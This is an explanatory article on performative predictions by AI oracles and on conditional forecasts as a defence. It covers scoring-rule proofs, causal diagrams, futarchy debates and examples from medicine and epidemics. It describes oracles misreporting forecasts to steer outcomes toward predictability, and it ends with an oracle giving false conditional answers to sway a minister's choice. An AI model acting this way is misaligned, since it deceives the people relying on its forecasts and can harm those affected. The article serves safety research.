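# Conditional scenario projections as a defence against self-affecting predictions from AI oracles

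## What is a self-affecting prediction, and why would an AI oracle exploit one?

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions or makes predictions. Researchers proposed the design because a very capable system that cannot trade, run machinery or contact people on its own has fewer ways to do damage, while its forecasts of markets, epidemics or the effects of a policy could still be very valuable. But people act on forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly sealed-off oracle would still affect the world through whoever reads its answers.

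A self-affecting prediction is one that changes the probability of the predicted event once someone reads it. Machine-learning researchers call such predictions performative. Many are harmless, and some are made in order to have this effect. A collision warning, for example, is meant to make the driver brake, which prevents the predicted collision. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that anyone who asks an oracle about future risks hopes for a prediction they can likewise keep from coming true. Oracles become a concern when designers reward them for accuracy, because the highest-scoring answer may be one that makes events easier to predict, whether or not anyone wants those events to happen.

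### Forecasts that fulfil or defeat themselves

The usual example of a self-fulfilling forecast is a bank run. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948), the essay that named the phenomenon, describes a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and the bank fails. Traffic forecasts tend to defeat themselves, because when a navigation service tells drivers that a road is clear, they switch to it and it fills up. Astronomers' predictions of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, have no effect on the comet.

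Doubts about forecasting human affairs are older than Merton's term. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting could not work with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with authority and reach would set off economic activity and so disturb what it forecast. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the formal reply. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, asked whether a public forecast could allow for its own effect and still come true. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices, and Simon wrote about election forecasts that draw voters to the likely winner or to the underdog.

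They concluded that a forecast can still be correct after people have reacted to it, provided the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. Such a forecast is called a fixed point. If the forecast is on the horizontal axis of a unit square and the resulting outcome is on the vertical axis, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. For example, a company in Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast earns 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast when one is published. The only forecast that comes true is 10.5, since publishing 6 leads to earnings of 7.8, and publishing 7.8 leads to 8.88.

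The continuity assumption is restrictive. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some later writers thought it so unlike social life that the 1954 result would rarely apply. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example in which continuity fails. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A forecast above 70% therefore lowers the risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%, so no forecast for this type of patient can be right.

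Even where a fixed point exists, the 1954 argument gives a forecaster no reason to report it. Armstrong and O'Rourke took up this question of motive for AI oracles in 2017, and proposed an oracle that is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general machine learning framework for self-affecting predictions, in which the data a model encounters after deployment depend on the model itself. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the work since then, claims that the effect occurs whenever a model's prediction concerns people. This is slightly overstated, since a forecast that nobody reads or uses changes nothing, but it is a fair warning for any forecast with an audience.

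### Why accuracy scores favour predictable outcomes

A scoring rule is a formula that rewards or penalises a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever occurred, so higher is better. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers use the negative of this score as the loss when they train large language models.

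Both rules are strictly proper, which means only the honest forecast gives the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects a Brier loss of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.22 from reporting 0.6 or 0.8.

The proviso matters because of how the expected loss breaks up. If the true probability is q, the expected Brier loss of reporting p is

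(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The squared bias, (p − q)², measures how far the reported probability p is from the true probability q. The outcome variance, q(1 − q), measures how uncertain the event is. It is largest at q = 0.5 and zero when the event is certain or impossible. If the forecast cannot affect q, the variance is fixed and the forecaster can only reduce the bias. If q depends on p, the forecaster can accept some bias in exchange for less variance.

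Suppose publishing p makes the true probability 0.2 + 0.6p. Substituting this for q gives an expected loss of 0.20 + 0.20p(1 − p).

| Report p | True probability q | Squared bias | Outcome variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

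A forecast of 0.5 is the only one that matches the probability it produces, but it also has the highest expected loss. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are each off by twenty percentage points, yet their expected loss is lower. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) contains a similar general result, that a predictor can be calibrated in a very strong sense against the outcomes it brings about and yet have the highest possible expected loss.

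Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means fitting the world as it stands, from steering, which means moving the world to where the prediction fits better. Changing the prediction from 0.5 to 0 is terrible learning, because the loss would have doubled from 0.25 to 0.50 if the probability had stayed at 0.5. But announcing the prediction also steers the probability down to 0.2, which cuts the loss by 0.30, to 0.20.

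The logarithmic score reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Its penalty for being certain and wrong is unbounded, so the oracle no longer benefits from reporting 0 or 1. However, the highest-scoring reports in the same example are about 0.165 and 0.835, which lead to true probabilities of roughly 0.30 and 0.70.

An oracle has an incentive to steer towards whatever outcome gives its forecast the best score, regardless of whether that outcome is good for anyone. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, where readers' responses make 10%, 60% and 90% all fixed points. Under their response curve, the forecast with the lowest expected Brier loss is that a run is certain. That forecast makes the true probability 94.6%, for a loss of 0.054, compared with 0.09 at the 10% fixed point. In Hudson's intensive care example, the best-scoring forecast of a patient's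 risk of death is exactly 70%, the highest that does not trigger extra care, so the actual risk stays at 90%. Hudson also repeats the extreme version of the worry, that "a dead human is more predictable than a live one". How far a system could follow this incentive depends on how much its readers let its answers influence them.

### How far the best report strays from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues show that the result in the worked example does not depend on its symmetry or on the strong influence of its forecasts. For any strictly proper scoring rule, they construct a world that damps the influence of forecasts and has a single fixed point, yet where some other report scores better. They also show that if the response to forecasts is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the probability that the best report is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside reports of 0 or 1.

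At a fixed point the prediction has no bias and the squared bias is at its minimum, so a small misreport adds very little to the loss. The misreport also shifts the outcome slightly, and the gain in predictability is proportional to that shift. An honest report can therefore be optimal only if this gain is zero at the fixed point. In the worked example the gain is zero at the fixed point of 0.5, by symmetry, but the loss is highest there, so the oracle still does better by misreporting.

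For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, their bound limits the gap between the best report and the resulting true probability to at most s × |p − 0.5|, where s is the steepest rate at which the true probability responds to the report. With s = 0.6, the gap can be no more than 0.30, and in the example it is 0.20. If s is only 0.1 and the fixed point is 0.7, the best report is 0.725 and the true probability is 0.7025, an error that few users would notice. An oracle therefore has little to gain from steering readers who barely respond to it, but the answers people most want from an oracle are the ones they intend to act on.

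With two outcomes, a scoring rule can make the gap between the oracle's best report and the distribution it produces as small as one likes. However, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule which achieves this must penalise errors vastly more at some probabilities than at others. It might, for example, penalise an error near two-thirds far more than the same error near one-half. A model trained on such a rule might forecast badly wherever the penalties were small, and the rule would still favour some fixed points over others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule closes the gap, and when the prediction's influence is weak, the unavoidable error shrinks only in proportion to that influence. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear response functions, the best report under the quadratic score (equivalent to Brier) lay on average 0.10, in Euclidean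 distance, from the distribution it produced.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, asked whether the threat of an audit would lead a forecaster to report the original probability, before the forecast affects it. The threat is an expected penalty that grows with the distance between the report and the original probability. In one version of the model, the true probability drifts toward the forecast, as with inflation. In another, a confident forecast pulls the probability back toward one-half, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home. A 90% forecast for a candidate with a 90% chance then cuts that chance to about 64%. Chan proves that under any strictly proper scoring rule, however large the penalty, reporting the original probability is not optimal unless that probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

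For the drift version with the Brier score, the best report is exactly p + α(2p − 1)/(k + 2 − 4α), where p is the original probability, α is the drift and k is the weight of the audit. This holds as long as the denominator is positive and the result stays between 0 and 1. A heavier audit makes the lie smaller by bringing the best report closer to p. For example, if p = 0.7 and α = 0.2, the best report is 0.767 without an audit, 0.725 with k = 2 and 0.707 with k = 10.

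Dropping the accuracy payment does work in Chan's model. With a flat fee and the audit penalty, the forecaster can gain only by avoiding the penalty, which it does by reporting honestly. Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. The auditor must also already have some idea of the right probability, and so has less need of an oracle.

### Would training produce a system that does this?

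The discussion so far concerns which report scores best, but there is a good argument that a trained model will not find that report. Developers mostly train forecasters on questions with known answers. Nothing the model outputs can change an election that is already over, so training by gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce its error, only rewards matching the record. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein add a point about simplicity. A model that reports its honest estimates and a model that maximises its expected score both have to compute the estimates, but the second must also work out which report would score best. That extra step does not improve the score on historical data, so training may never build it.

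Updating on live outcomes doesn't necessarily teach a forecaster to steer them either. In the worked example, a forecaster that moves its report to the last observed frequency goes from 0.9 to 0.74, 0.644 and 0.586, and eventually settles at 0.5, the honest report with the worst score.

Hudson's 2025 paper lists four routes by which the incentive could still arise. The first is search inside the model. A system that compares candidate predictions by expected score, whether by design or because it has learned to, will count each candidate's effects as well as its accuracy. The second is selection pressure outside gradient descent, for instance when a developer keeps whichever copies score best, or customers stay with whichever vendor's forecasts come true. The third is generalisation. Historical data contain no case in which the model's own answer mattered, so they don't determine what the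 model will do when its answers begin to matter. A model that describes the world as it would be without the forecast would have looked the same in training as one that picks the forecast that scores best once its effects are counted. The fourth is that developers may come to build powerful models by some process other than gradient updates, in which case the reassuring argument about gradients would no longer apply.

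Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the effect of selection pressure in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Their learner predicts two quantities that vary randomly around zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step, which reduces future errors. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the learners often accepted larger errors now to make later predictions easier, even though the loss function was unchanged.

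A companion test suggests that the risk isn't limited to exotic training methods. A learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, where defecting always gives more reward now and cooperating gives more reward one round later. The researchers used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, set it to value only the present reward, and gave it no outer selection loop. It still kept cooperating in three runs out of five. Its exploration routine made each move resemble the one before, so cooperating was correlated with higher reward, and Q-learning wrongly credited that reward to the current move.

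Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices alter both what users like and which users stay. Population-based training made it predict accurately sooner and shifted its audience faster and further, though the extra shift appeared only in learners above 60% accuracy. They tried to prevent this by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner collects the reward for a change it caused. This worked in the two small tests but failed in the recommender. All of these are toy environments built with an opportunity to steer, so the results don't show how often real training would find one. They do show that a developer can expose the incentive by changing only the training procedure.

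### When an accurate forecast does harm anyway

A forecast can do harm without any incentive behind it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical case from cancer care. A hospital has been giving palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves the treatment for patients with a good prognosis, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped. They now die sooner, as the model predicted. If the hospital checks the model, it finds that the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before.

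Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a simplified case with one yes-or-no patient feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. They prove that if the treatment helps every group and doctors give it to those with the better forecast, the model's ability to distinguish patients who will have the outcome from those who won't cannot fall after deployment. If the old policy was to treat everyone, deploying the model does harm. Requiring the model to be calibrated, so that about 30% of patients given a 30% chance have the outcome, does not solve the problem. They show that a model that is well calibrated both on the old records and after doctors start using it has not changed the outcomes, and so was useless for the decision.

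This kind of harm is hard to catch because a record of correct predictions seems like a reason to trust the predictor. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* gives predictive policing as an example. Software marks a district as a likely trouble spot, the police send more patrols, and the patrols record more offences. The figures then seem to confirm the prediction, even if the underlying amount of crime never changed. In the hospital, the doctors asked how long each patient would live, but they needed to know how long each would live with and without radiotherapy.

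### Asking for conditional answers

One proposed defence is to ask an oracle only for conditional forecasts, which predict, for each action the reader might take, what would happen if that action were carried out. Hudson argues that a forecast affects the outcome through the reader's reaction, so a forecast that takes the reaction as given leaves the oracle no influence to exploit, provided it can't affect the outcome in any other way.

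Each of these answers is closer to a scenario projection than to an ordinary forecast. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, so it includes a judgement about what people will do, whereas a scenario projection is a claim about what would happen if listed assumptions held. For instance, a projection might be that weekly hospital admissions would peak near 900 if 60% of people over 65 took a booster by November and no new variant spread. If only 30% take the booster and admissions reach 1,400, a forecast of 900 was wrong, but we can't tell from the 1,400 admissions whether the projection was right, because its booster assumption didn't hold.

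## When does conditioning on an intervention remove the prediction's influence?

Hudson's case for conditional questions depends on the assumption that a forecast affects the outcome only through the reader's reaction. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) express this assumption as a condition that one can check on a causal diagram, and prove what follows if it holds or fails.

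### From forecast to action to outcome

The diagram has three variables: the forecast F, the action A that someone takes after reading it, and the outcome Y. An arrow means that one variable influences another. In the simplest case there are two arrows:

F → A → Y

For example, a health agency publishes a forecast, ministers decide whether to impose social distancing, and their decision affects how many people fall ill. The forecast influences the number of cases only through that decision, so once we know what the ministers decided, also knowing the forecast doesn't help us predict cases. If two countries have identical epidemics and both impose distancing, one after a gloomy forecast and the other after a cheerful one, we should expect the same number of cases in both.

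A target is forecast-invariant if its distribution, given the action, doesn't depend on the forecast. In symbols, P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A), where do(F) means someone sets the forecast from outside. The conditional question then has exactly one correct answer, P(Y | A), and publishing that answer doesn't change it.

Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with a stylised Covid example. Ministers impose distancing if an agency forecasts a probability of a large outbreak above one-half, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. If the agency forecasts 80%, ministers act and the true probability drops to zero. If it forecasts 30%, they do nothing and the outbreak is certain, so no single number can be right. Suppose the agency instead forecasts 100% without distancing and 0% with it. Ministers choose the action with the lower number, distancing, and there is no large outbreak, as forecast.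 The forecast for no distancing was also correct, although it is never tested.

The paper's Theorem 1 shows how far this generalises. Take a causal diagram, and consider every world that fits it, meaning every way of filling in the probabilities. Four statements are then equivalent:

- In every such world, some conditional forecast is correct for all the actions that people might take after reading it.
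- In every such world, some conditional forecast is correct for all actions, including those that nobody would take.
- In every such world, the target is forecast-invariant.
- In the diagram, the action separates the forecast from the outcome.

Separation is therefore the only property of a diagram that can guarantee a correct answer. Without it, a correct answer may still exist in some worlds. For example, the company in Armstrong and O'Rorke's simulation had a fixed point at 10.5 with no conditioning. But someone who knows only the diagram can't tell whether they are in one of those worlds.

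The theorem assumes that the actions are discrete and that no hidden cause affects both the outcome and either the forecast or the action. In an appendix, Boeken and colleagues let the forecast draw on background information, such as current hospital admissions, that may have hidden links to the outcome. The question must then be conditional on that information as well as on the action. The theorem also does not cover the oracle's incentives. Even when a correct answer exists, the oracle can gain by misreporting on actions that its own answers keep people from choosing.

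Boeken and colleagues point out that climate projections have the same form, because they state how warm the planet would become under each of several emissions scenarios. Separation is plausible here, since the atmosphere responds to emissions and is unaffected by reports about them. It is much less plausible for projections of the damage from warming, because that damage depends on how well people prepare after reading the projections. Boeken and colleagues concede that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice, and it can fail in at least three ways.

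### Other routes from forecast to outcome

The forecast may affect the outcome even if it has no effect on which action is taken. If a health agency says that deaths will probably be high if schools stay open, some parents will keep their children at home and some older people will stop going out whatever ministers decide about schools. Similarly, if a central bank publishes a forecast that a rise in interest rates would be followed by a deep recession, firms may cut investment before the bank decides whether to raise them.

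If the published forecast can still affect the outcome once the intervention is fixed, a conditional forecast has the same problems as an unconditional one. Suppose that with schools open, the chance of high deaths is 84% minus one-fifth of the published figure, because a higher figure makes people more careful. If the agency publishes 84%, the chance falls to about 67%. If it publishes 70%, the chance is also 70%, so the forecast is accurate. But an oracle that minimises its expected Brier score would report about 67%, which leads to a true chance of about 71%. It scores slightly better by understating the risk than by reporting the accurate 70%, even though the forecast is conditional on schools staying open.

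To prove that separation is necessary, Boeken and colleagues construct a more extreme case, in which people's responses to the forecast affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the action. If the forecast predicts certain disaster under at least one action, people's responses prevent disaster under all of them, so the forecast is wrong wherever it predicted certain disaster. If it doesn't predict certain disaster under any action, their responses make disaster certain under all of them, so the forecast is wrong about every action. The action has no effect on the outcome here, so conditioning on it can't help.

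How much this matters depends on who sees the prediction. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, distinguish local predictions about one person, such as a patient's risk score, from predictions with diffuse effects on a whole population. They give the example of an epidemic model whose readers limit their contacts and so undermine the model's assumptions. A risk score that only the treating doctor sees can affect the patient in few ways other than through the treatment. People across the country can react to a national epidemic projection whatever intervention it is conditioned on, and modellers have seen published scenarios change behaviour.

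One remedy is to put the other routes into the condition. A can be a bundle of variables in the theorem, so the agency could ask what would happen if schools stayed open and people cut their contacts by 30%. This restores separation if the bundle covers every route, but it makes the answer less useful, because ministers can close schools but can't directly set how frightened people are. To choose between opening and closing, they need to know how people will behave in each case, and that behaviour may depend on the forecast.

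Another option is to keep the forecast private, provided its readers can keep a secret and don't need to justify their decision in public. Boeken and colleagues also mention a third option, which is to forecast only the near future. In 2020, a group of Covid forecasters in Germany and Poland predicted only the next few weeks, too soon for new public health measures to have much effect on the numbers. This works without conditioning, but it rules out most questions people would want to ask an oracle.

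### Actions described too coarsely

A prediction can also affect the outcome through details that the description of the action leaves open. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks for predictions about lunch at each nearby restaurant without saying what she would order. If the predictor says she won't enjoy a restaurant, she may go there anyway and order something cheap. The prediction has then affected her lunch, even though it was conditional on her choosing that restaurant.

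Suppose the professor has a 90% chance of enjoying the tasting menu and a 20% chance of enjoying the soup. She orders the tasting menu if the forecast for the restaurant is above one-half, and the soup otherwise. Forecasts of 90% and 20% are then both self-fulfilling, but 90% has the lower expected Brier loss, at 0.09 against 0.16. The oracle therefore prefers the forecast that happens to suit the professor. If the soup had a 2% chance instead, a 2% forecast would have an expected loss of about 0.02, and the oracle would do better by giving that forecast and leading her to order a dish she would be very unlikely to enjoy.

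Almost any policy leaves open details that the prediction can still influence. "Close the schools" doesn't specify for how long, for which ages, or whether nurses' children may still attend. Officials can also vary how hard they try. A minister who reads that a vaccination campaign would probably fail may still launch it, but with a smaller budget and less of her own time.

Hudson proposes describing actions in more detail. He notes that any division of the options reduces the forecast's influence and that finer divisions reduce it further, though the list of actions may become enormous. He proves that a reader can search such a list efficiently by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining options with the other, so a million options take about twenty comparisons. The professor could ask first about cuisines, then about restaurants, then about dishes. The proof relies on a particular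 way of scoring several competing predictors, and it assumes that someone has written the list. For most real decisions, nobody can write down every relevant detail in advance. The practical aim is to specify the details that affect the outcome and that a reader might plausibly change in response to the forecast.

### When action and outcome share a hidden cause

The third failure can occur even if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and the action is fully described. Suppose severe and mild epidemic waves are equally common, and officials can tell them apart and usually close schools in severe ones.

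| Wave | How often officials close schools | Chance of high deaths, schools open | Chance of high deaths, schools closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Mild | 10% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Closing schools lowers the chance of high deaths in both severe and mild waves. Suppose an observer records 100 waves of each kind. Officials close schools in 90 severe waves and 10 mild ones, and deaths are high in 45 of those severe waves and 1 of those mild ones, or 46% of the waves with closures. They leave schools open in the other 10 severe waves and 90 mild ones, and deaths are high in 8 of those severe waves and 18 of those mild ones, or 26% of the waves without closures. Someone who read these percentages as effects would wrongly conclude that closing schools raises the chance of high deaths.

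To find the effect of closing schools, we ask what would happen if officials closed them regardless of severity. Deaths would be high in 50 of the severe waves and 10 of the mild ones, or 60 out of 200 (30%). If officials always left schools open, deaths would be high in 80 of the severe waves and 20 of the mild ones, or 100 out of 200 (50%). Imposing closure therefore lowers the chance of high deaths from 50% to 30%.

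Statisticians write the observed figure as P(Y | A) and the imposed one as P(Y | do(A)). Here, P(Y | A) is the probability of high deaths given that we learn the schools are closed. Learning this suggests that the wave is severe. P(Y | do(A)) is the probability of high deaths if the minister closes the schools whatever the severity, in which case her decision is no evidence of how severe the wave is.

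Another defect of the observed figure is that it depends on the officials' habits, which a forecast can change. Suppose an oracle's answers persuade officials to close schools in 90% of mild waves too. Of 200 waves they now close schools in 180, and deaths are high in 45 + 9 = 54 of these, or 30%. A forecast of 46% given closure was right before anyone read it and is wrong afterwards, although the disease and the effect of closure haven't changed. In the diagram, the forecast and the severity of the wave both point into the action. They start out unrelated but become related among waves where officials closed the schools, because a closure that the forecast explains is weaker evidence of a severe wave. Conditioning on the action therefore creates a new link between the forecast and the outcome.

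An intervention avoids both defects because setting the action from outside removes every arrow into it, including those from the severity of the wave and from the forecast. The answers 0.30 and 0.50 stay the same whatever officials usually do and whatever the oracle predicts, provided the forecast has no other route to the outcome. The question must therefore state an intervention. If the oracle can observe how severe the wave is, it can also answer separately for each level of severity, and the figures are then the same whether the action is observed or imposed. In a severe wave, they are 0.5 with closure and 0.8 without it.

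A model graded against ordinary records would learn to give the observed figure, even if every question correctly asked about an intervention. Among the waves in which officials chose to close schools, a forecast of the observed 46% has an expected Brier loss of 0.248, while the correct interventional answer of 30% has a higher loss of 0.274.

Zezulka and Genin discuss a medical example in which records were misleading in this way. A model built on data from Pittsburgh predicted that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was accurate, but only because doctors had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to admit, they would have sent asthmatics home, and many more of them might have died.

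Zezulka and Genin argue that a risk score of this kind is ambiguous. "This worker is at high risk of long-term unemployment" could mean that she will probably stay unemployed unless someone helps her, or that she will stay unemployed whatever anyone does. One caseworker will therefore give her a place on a training course, while another will refuse her one because they think it wouldn't help. Zezulka and Genin recommend predicting what would happen to each person under each option, so that people who disagree about a policy's goals can still use the same predictions. Sometimes these predictions also resolve the disagreement. In Swiss employment data, they found that high-risk workers had been less likely to get into the most effective programmes but tended to benefit more from them. Giving these workers priority would have narrowed the gender gap in re-employment without raising long-term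 unemployment overall, so people who cared about need and people who cared about efficiency could have agreed on it.

### Do conditional markets reveal causal effects?

Researchers and bloggers have argued for years about whether conditional prediction markets confuse these two quantities. In such a market, people trade contracts on an outcome and get their money back if a stated condition doesn't hold. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using these markets to govern, a system he called futarchy. Traders bet on what national welfare will be if a policy is adopted and if it is rejected, and the government chooses the option with the higher price. This is the same as asking an oracle for conditional forecasts and following them, except that the forecaster is a crowd.

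Anders_H (2015) raised an early objection in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. In his example, the fate of North Korea's leader affects both who wins the American election and whether the United States suffers a nuclear attack. Traders should then price an attack differently depending on who wins, even if the winner has no influence on whether it happens.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives an example in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* in which traders believe that Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk as chief executive. They have also heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates him and wants to ruin him. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true, and she may go on to damage the company. The price of Tesla shares conditional on his dismissal could therefore be low even though traders think dismissing him would help.

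Letting the market make the decision does not necessarily help either. Dynomight imagines a market on two coins in which the coin with the higher price will be flipped, its contracts pay $1 for heads, and trades on the other coin are refunded. Everyone knows that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but traders should pay more for B, because if other people discover that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and its buyers will get their money back, while if they discover that it always lands heads, the contract pays out. When someone ran this as a real market, traders did bid B far above A.

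Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts solves the problem as long as traders get their money back whenever the price is too low. Two traders may agree about what happens when the bet stands but disagree about what would have happened in the cancelled cases had the action been taken. They expect the same payout, so they will pay the same price, even though they disagree about how good the action is.

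Hanson himself gives the strongest reply in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. He accepts that both versions of the coin market he considers give badly biased prices, but argues that the bias requires three events in order: traders set a price, new information comes out, and someone uses that information to decide. If the decision immediately follows the price and uses only information traders already have, traders learn nothing new about the outcome from it, and the conditional price is also the causal price. In the real coin market, the organiser revealed the nature of coin B a day before closing, and the prices were right by the close. Hanson therefore recommends letting insiders trade and announcing the time of the decision shortly beforehand. If the time is uncertain, the market can offer "wait and decide later" as another option at each step.

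The school example supports him. The misleading figures of 46% and 26% arose because officials could see how severe the wave was but the observer couldn't. If officials traded too, or published what they knew, the price in a severe wave would settle at 0.5 with closure and 0.8 without.

*Futarchy is Parasitic on What It Tries to Govern* argues that a market creates its own hidden causes even when it alone makes the decision. Its example is a proposal to build a bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars. The statue is a waste of money, but if traders believe the market would approve it only when the economy is strong, they will expect welfare to be higher if it is approved. They then bid up the price, and the bull gets built. In the essay's model, suppose good and bad times are equally likely and differ by 0.5 in welfare, and the chance of approval is 60% in good times and 40%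 in bad. This correlation alone makes expected welfare 0.10 higher given approval than given rejection, which is enough to hide the harm from a policy that lowers welfare by 0.05.

This is a real possibility, but Hanson's reply still has some force. As the close approaches, traders can see the prices that will determine the decision, so approval itself reveals little more about the economy. The price of the option about to lose is harder to trust. Bets on that option are about to be cancelled, so nobody loses much by leaving its price wrong, and a false belief about what rejection would mean can persist. One commenter on Dynomight's essay makes a similar point, saying that prices for unlikely actions are unreliable but that the argument weakens as an action comes closer to being chosen.

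Both sides agree that randomising helps, because a decision made by coin flip carries no information about the world. Hanson suggests in *Decision Selection Bias* that a futarchy could randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept, which would do less harm than adopting bad policies at random. The essay on the bronze bull replies that deciding 5% of cases by coin flip weakens the correlation between the decision and the state of the world by only 5% if those cases are mixed in with the rest.

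The cleaner design is to let bets stand only when the coin flip made the decision. According to the essay, a company bidding for a contract could then buy influence cheaply, because its bets would rarely stand but officials would still act on the price. If 1% of cases were random and officials followed the price in 80% of the others, the company could afford to stake about 160 times the value of the contract. Manipulation is therefore a serious worry, but it doesn't follow that traders would return to pricing the correlation, as the essay also claims. A trader with no stake in the decision gets paid only when a coin flip made it, so what officials do in the other cases doesn't affect her payoff.

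There is little evidence from practice. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like certain car features, conditional on the company testing them. Features that traded at low and intermediate prices did much worse than their prices implied. The essay suggests that traders thought Ford would test a feature only if it had some merit, but it calls this evidence circumstantial. Ford may also have cancelled some of the bets.

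Despite the posts' titles, both sides accept that a conditional price can mislead when the decision reflects information that the price doesn't. They mostly disagree about how often institutions can avoid this. The same problem can arise with an AI oracle. If a minister knows something about the epidemic that the oracle doesn't, the oracle has reason to treat her choice as evidence of what she knows. She can tell the oracle everything she knows, which is equivalent to letting insiders trade. Or she can ask about an intervention and have the developer train and grade the oracle on cases where the action was independent of hidden causes.

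### Measuring the influence instead of removing it

Another approach is to leave the prediction's influence in place and estimate it. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, treat the prediction itself as the intervention. They ask what outcome to expect for a person with features x if someone sets the prediction about them to ŷ, which they write as E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]. For example, a bank might want to know how likely an applicant is to repay if its model classifies her as high-risk and the bank therefore charges her a higher interest rate. With this function, the bank could estimate the effects of a new model before deploying it.

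Most models always give the same prediction for the same features, so the bank's records contain only one prediction for each kind of applicant. Nobody can tell from these records whether applicants defaulted because of their circumstances or because of the prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that in general the prediction's effect can't be recovered from such data, however much of it there is.

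Three situations allow the prediction's effect on outcomes to be separated from the effects of the features. The simplest is when predictions contain some randomness, so that similar people receive different ones. The second is when predictions come in a few discrete grades. Loan applicants just above and just below a cut-off are almost identical but get different grades, so a jump in defaults at the cut-off must come from the grade. The third is when the model is more complicated than the world it describes. If outcomes depend linearly on income but the model's predictions curve, any curve in the outcomes must come from the predictions. The second and third situations also require the effects of the features and the prediction to add up without interacting.

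Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this on census income data with simulated effects of the predictions. In all three situations, a model that took the earlier prediction as an extra input was about as accurate under a new predictor as one trained on data from that predictor. When the earlier predictions were a fixed linear function of the features, adding them as an input made the results worse.

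Unlike conditioning on an action, this method doesn't require the modeller to list the actions or to know how the prediction affects the outcome. But it assumes that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else, and that predictions change outcomes without changing people's features. It also needs many comparable cases with a recorded prediction for each. A lender has thousands of applicants, though regulators wouldn't let it assign interest rates at random. An agency that publishes one national forecast per epidemic wave has almost no comparable cases, and each forecast reaches everyone at once.

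Where randomisation is possible, it could also test forecast-invariance directly. A hospital group could randomise which of several reasonable forecasts each doctor sees, and record the forecast, the treatment and the outcome. If patients who got the same treatment fared differently depending on the forecast, the forecast affected them other than through the treatment, the treatment was described too coarsely, or doctors were acting on something that isn't in the records.

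## Can a predictor still steer the choice through its conditional answers?

If a forecast affects the outcome only through the reader's action, each conditional question has exactly one right answer, but an oracle that maximises its score may still give a wrong one. A minister who asks what would happen with schools open and with schools closed can do only one of the two, so she can check only one of the answers. The oracle can give a false answer about the other option to influence her choice without lowering its score.

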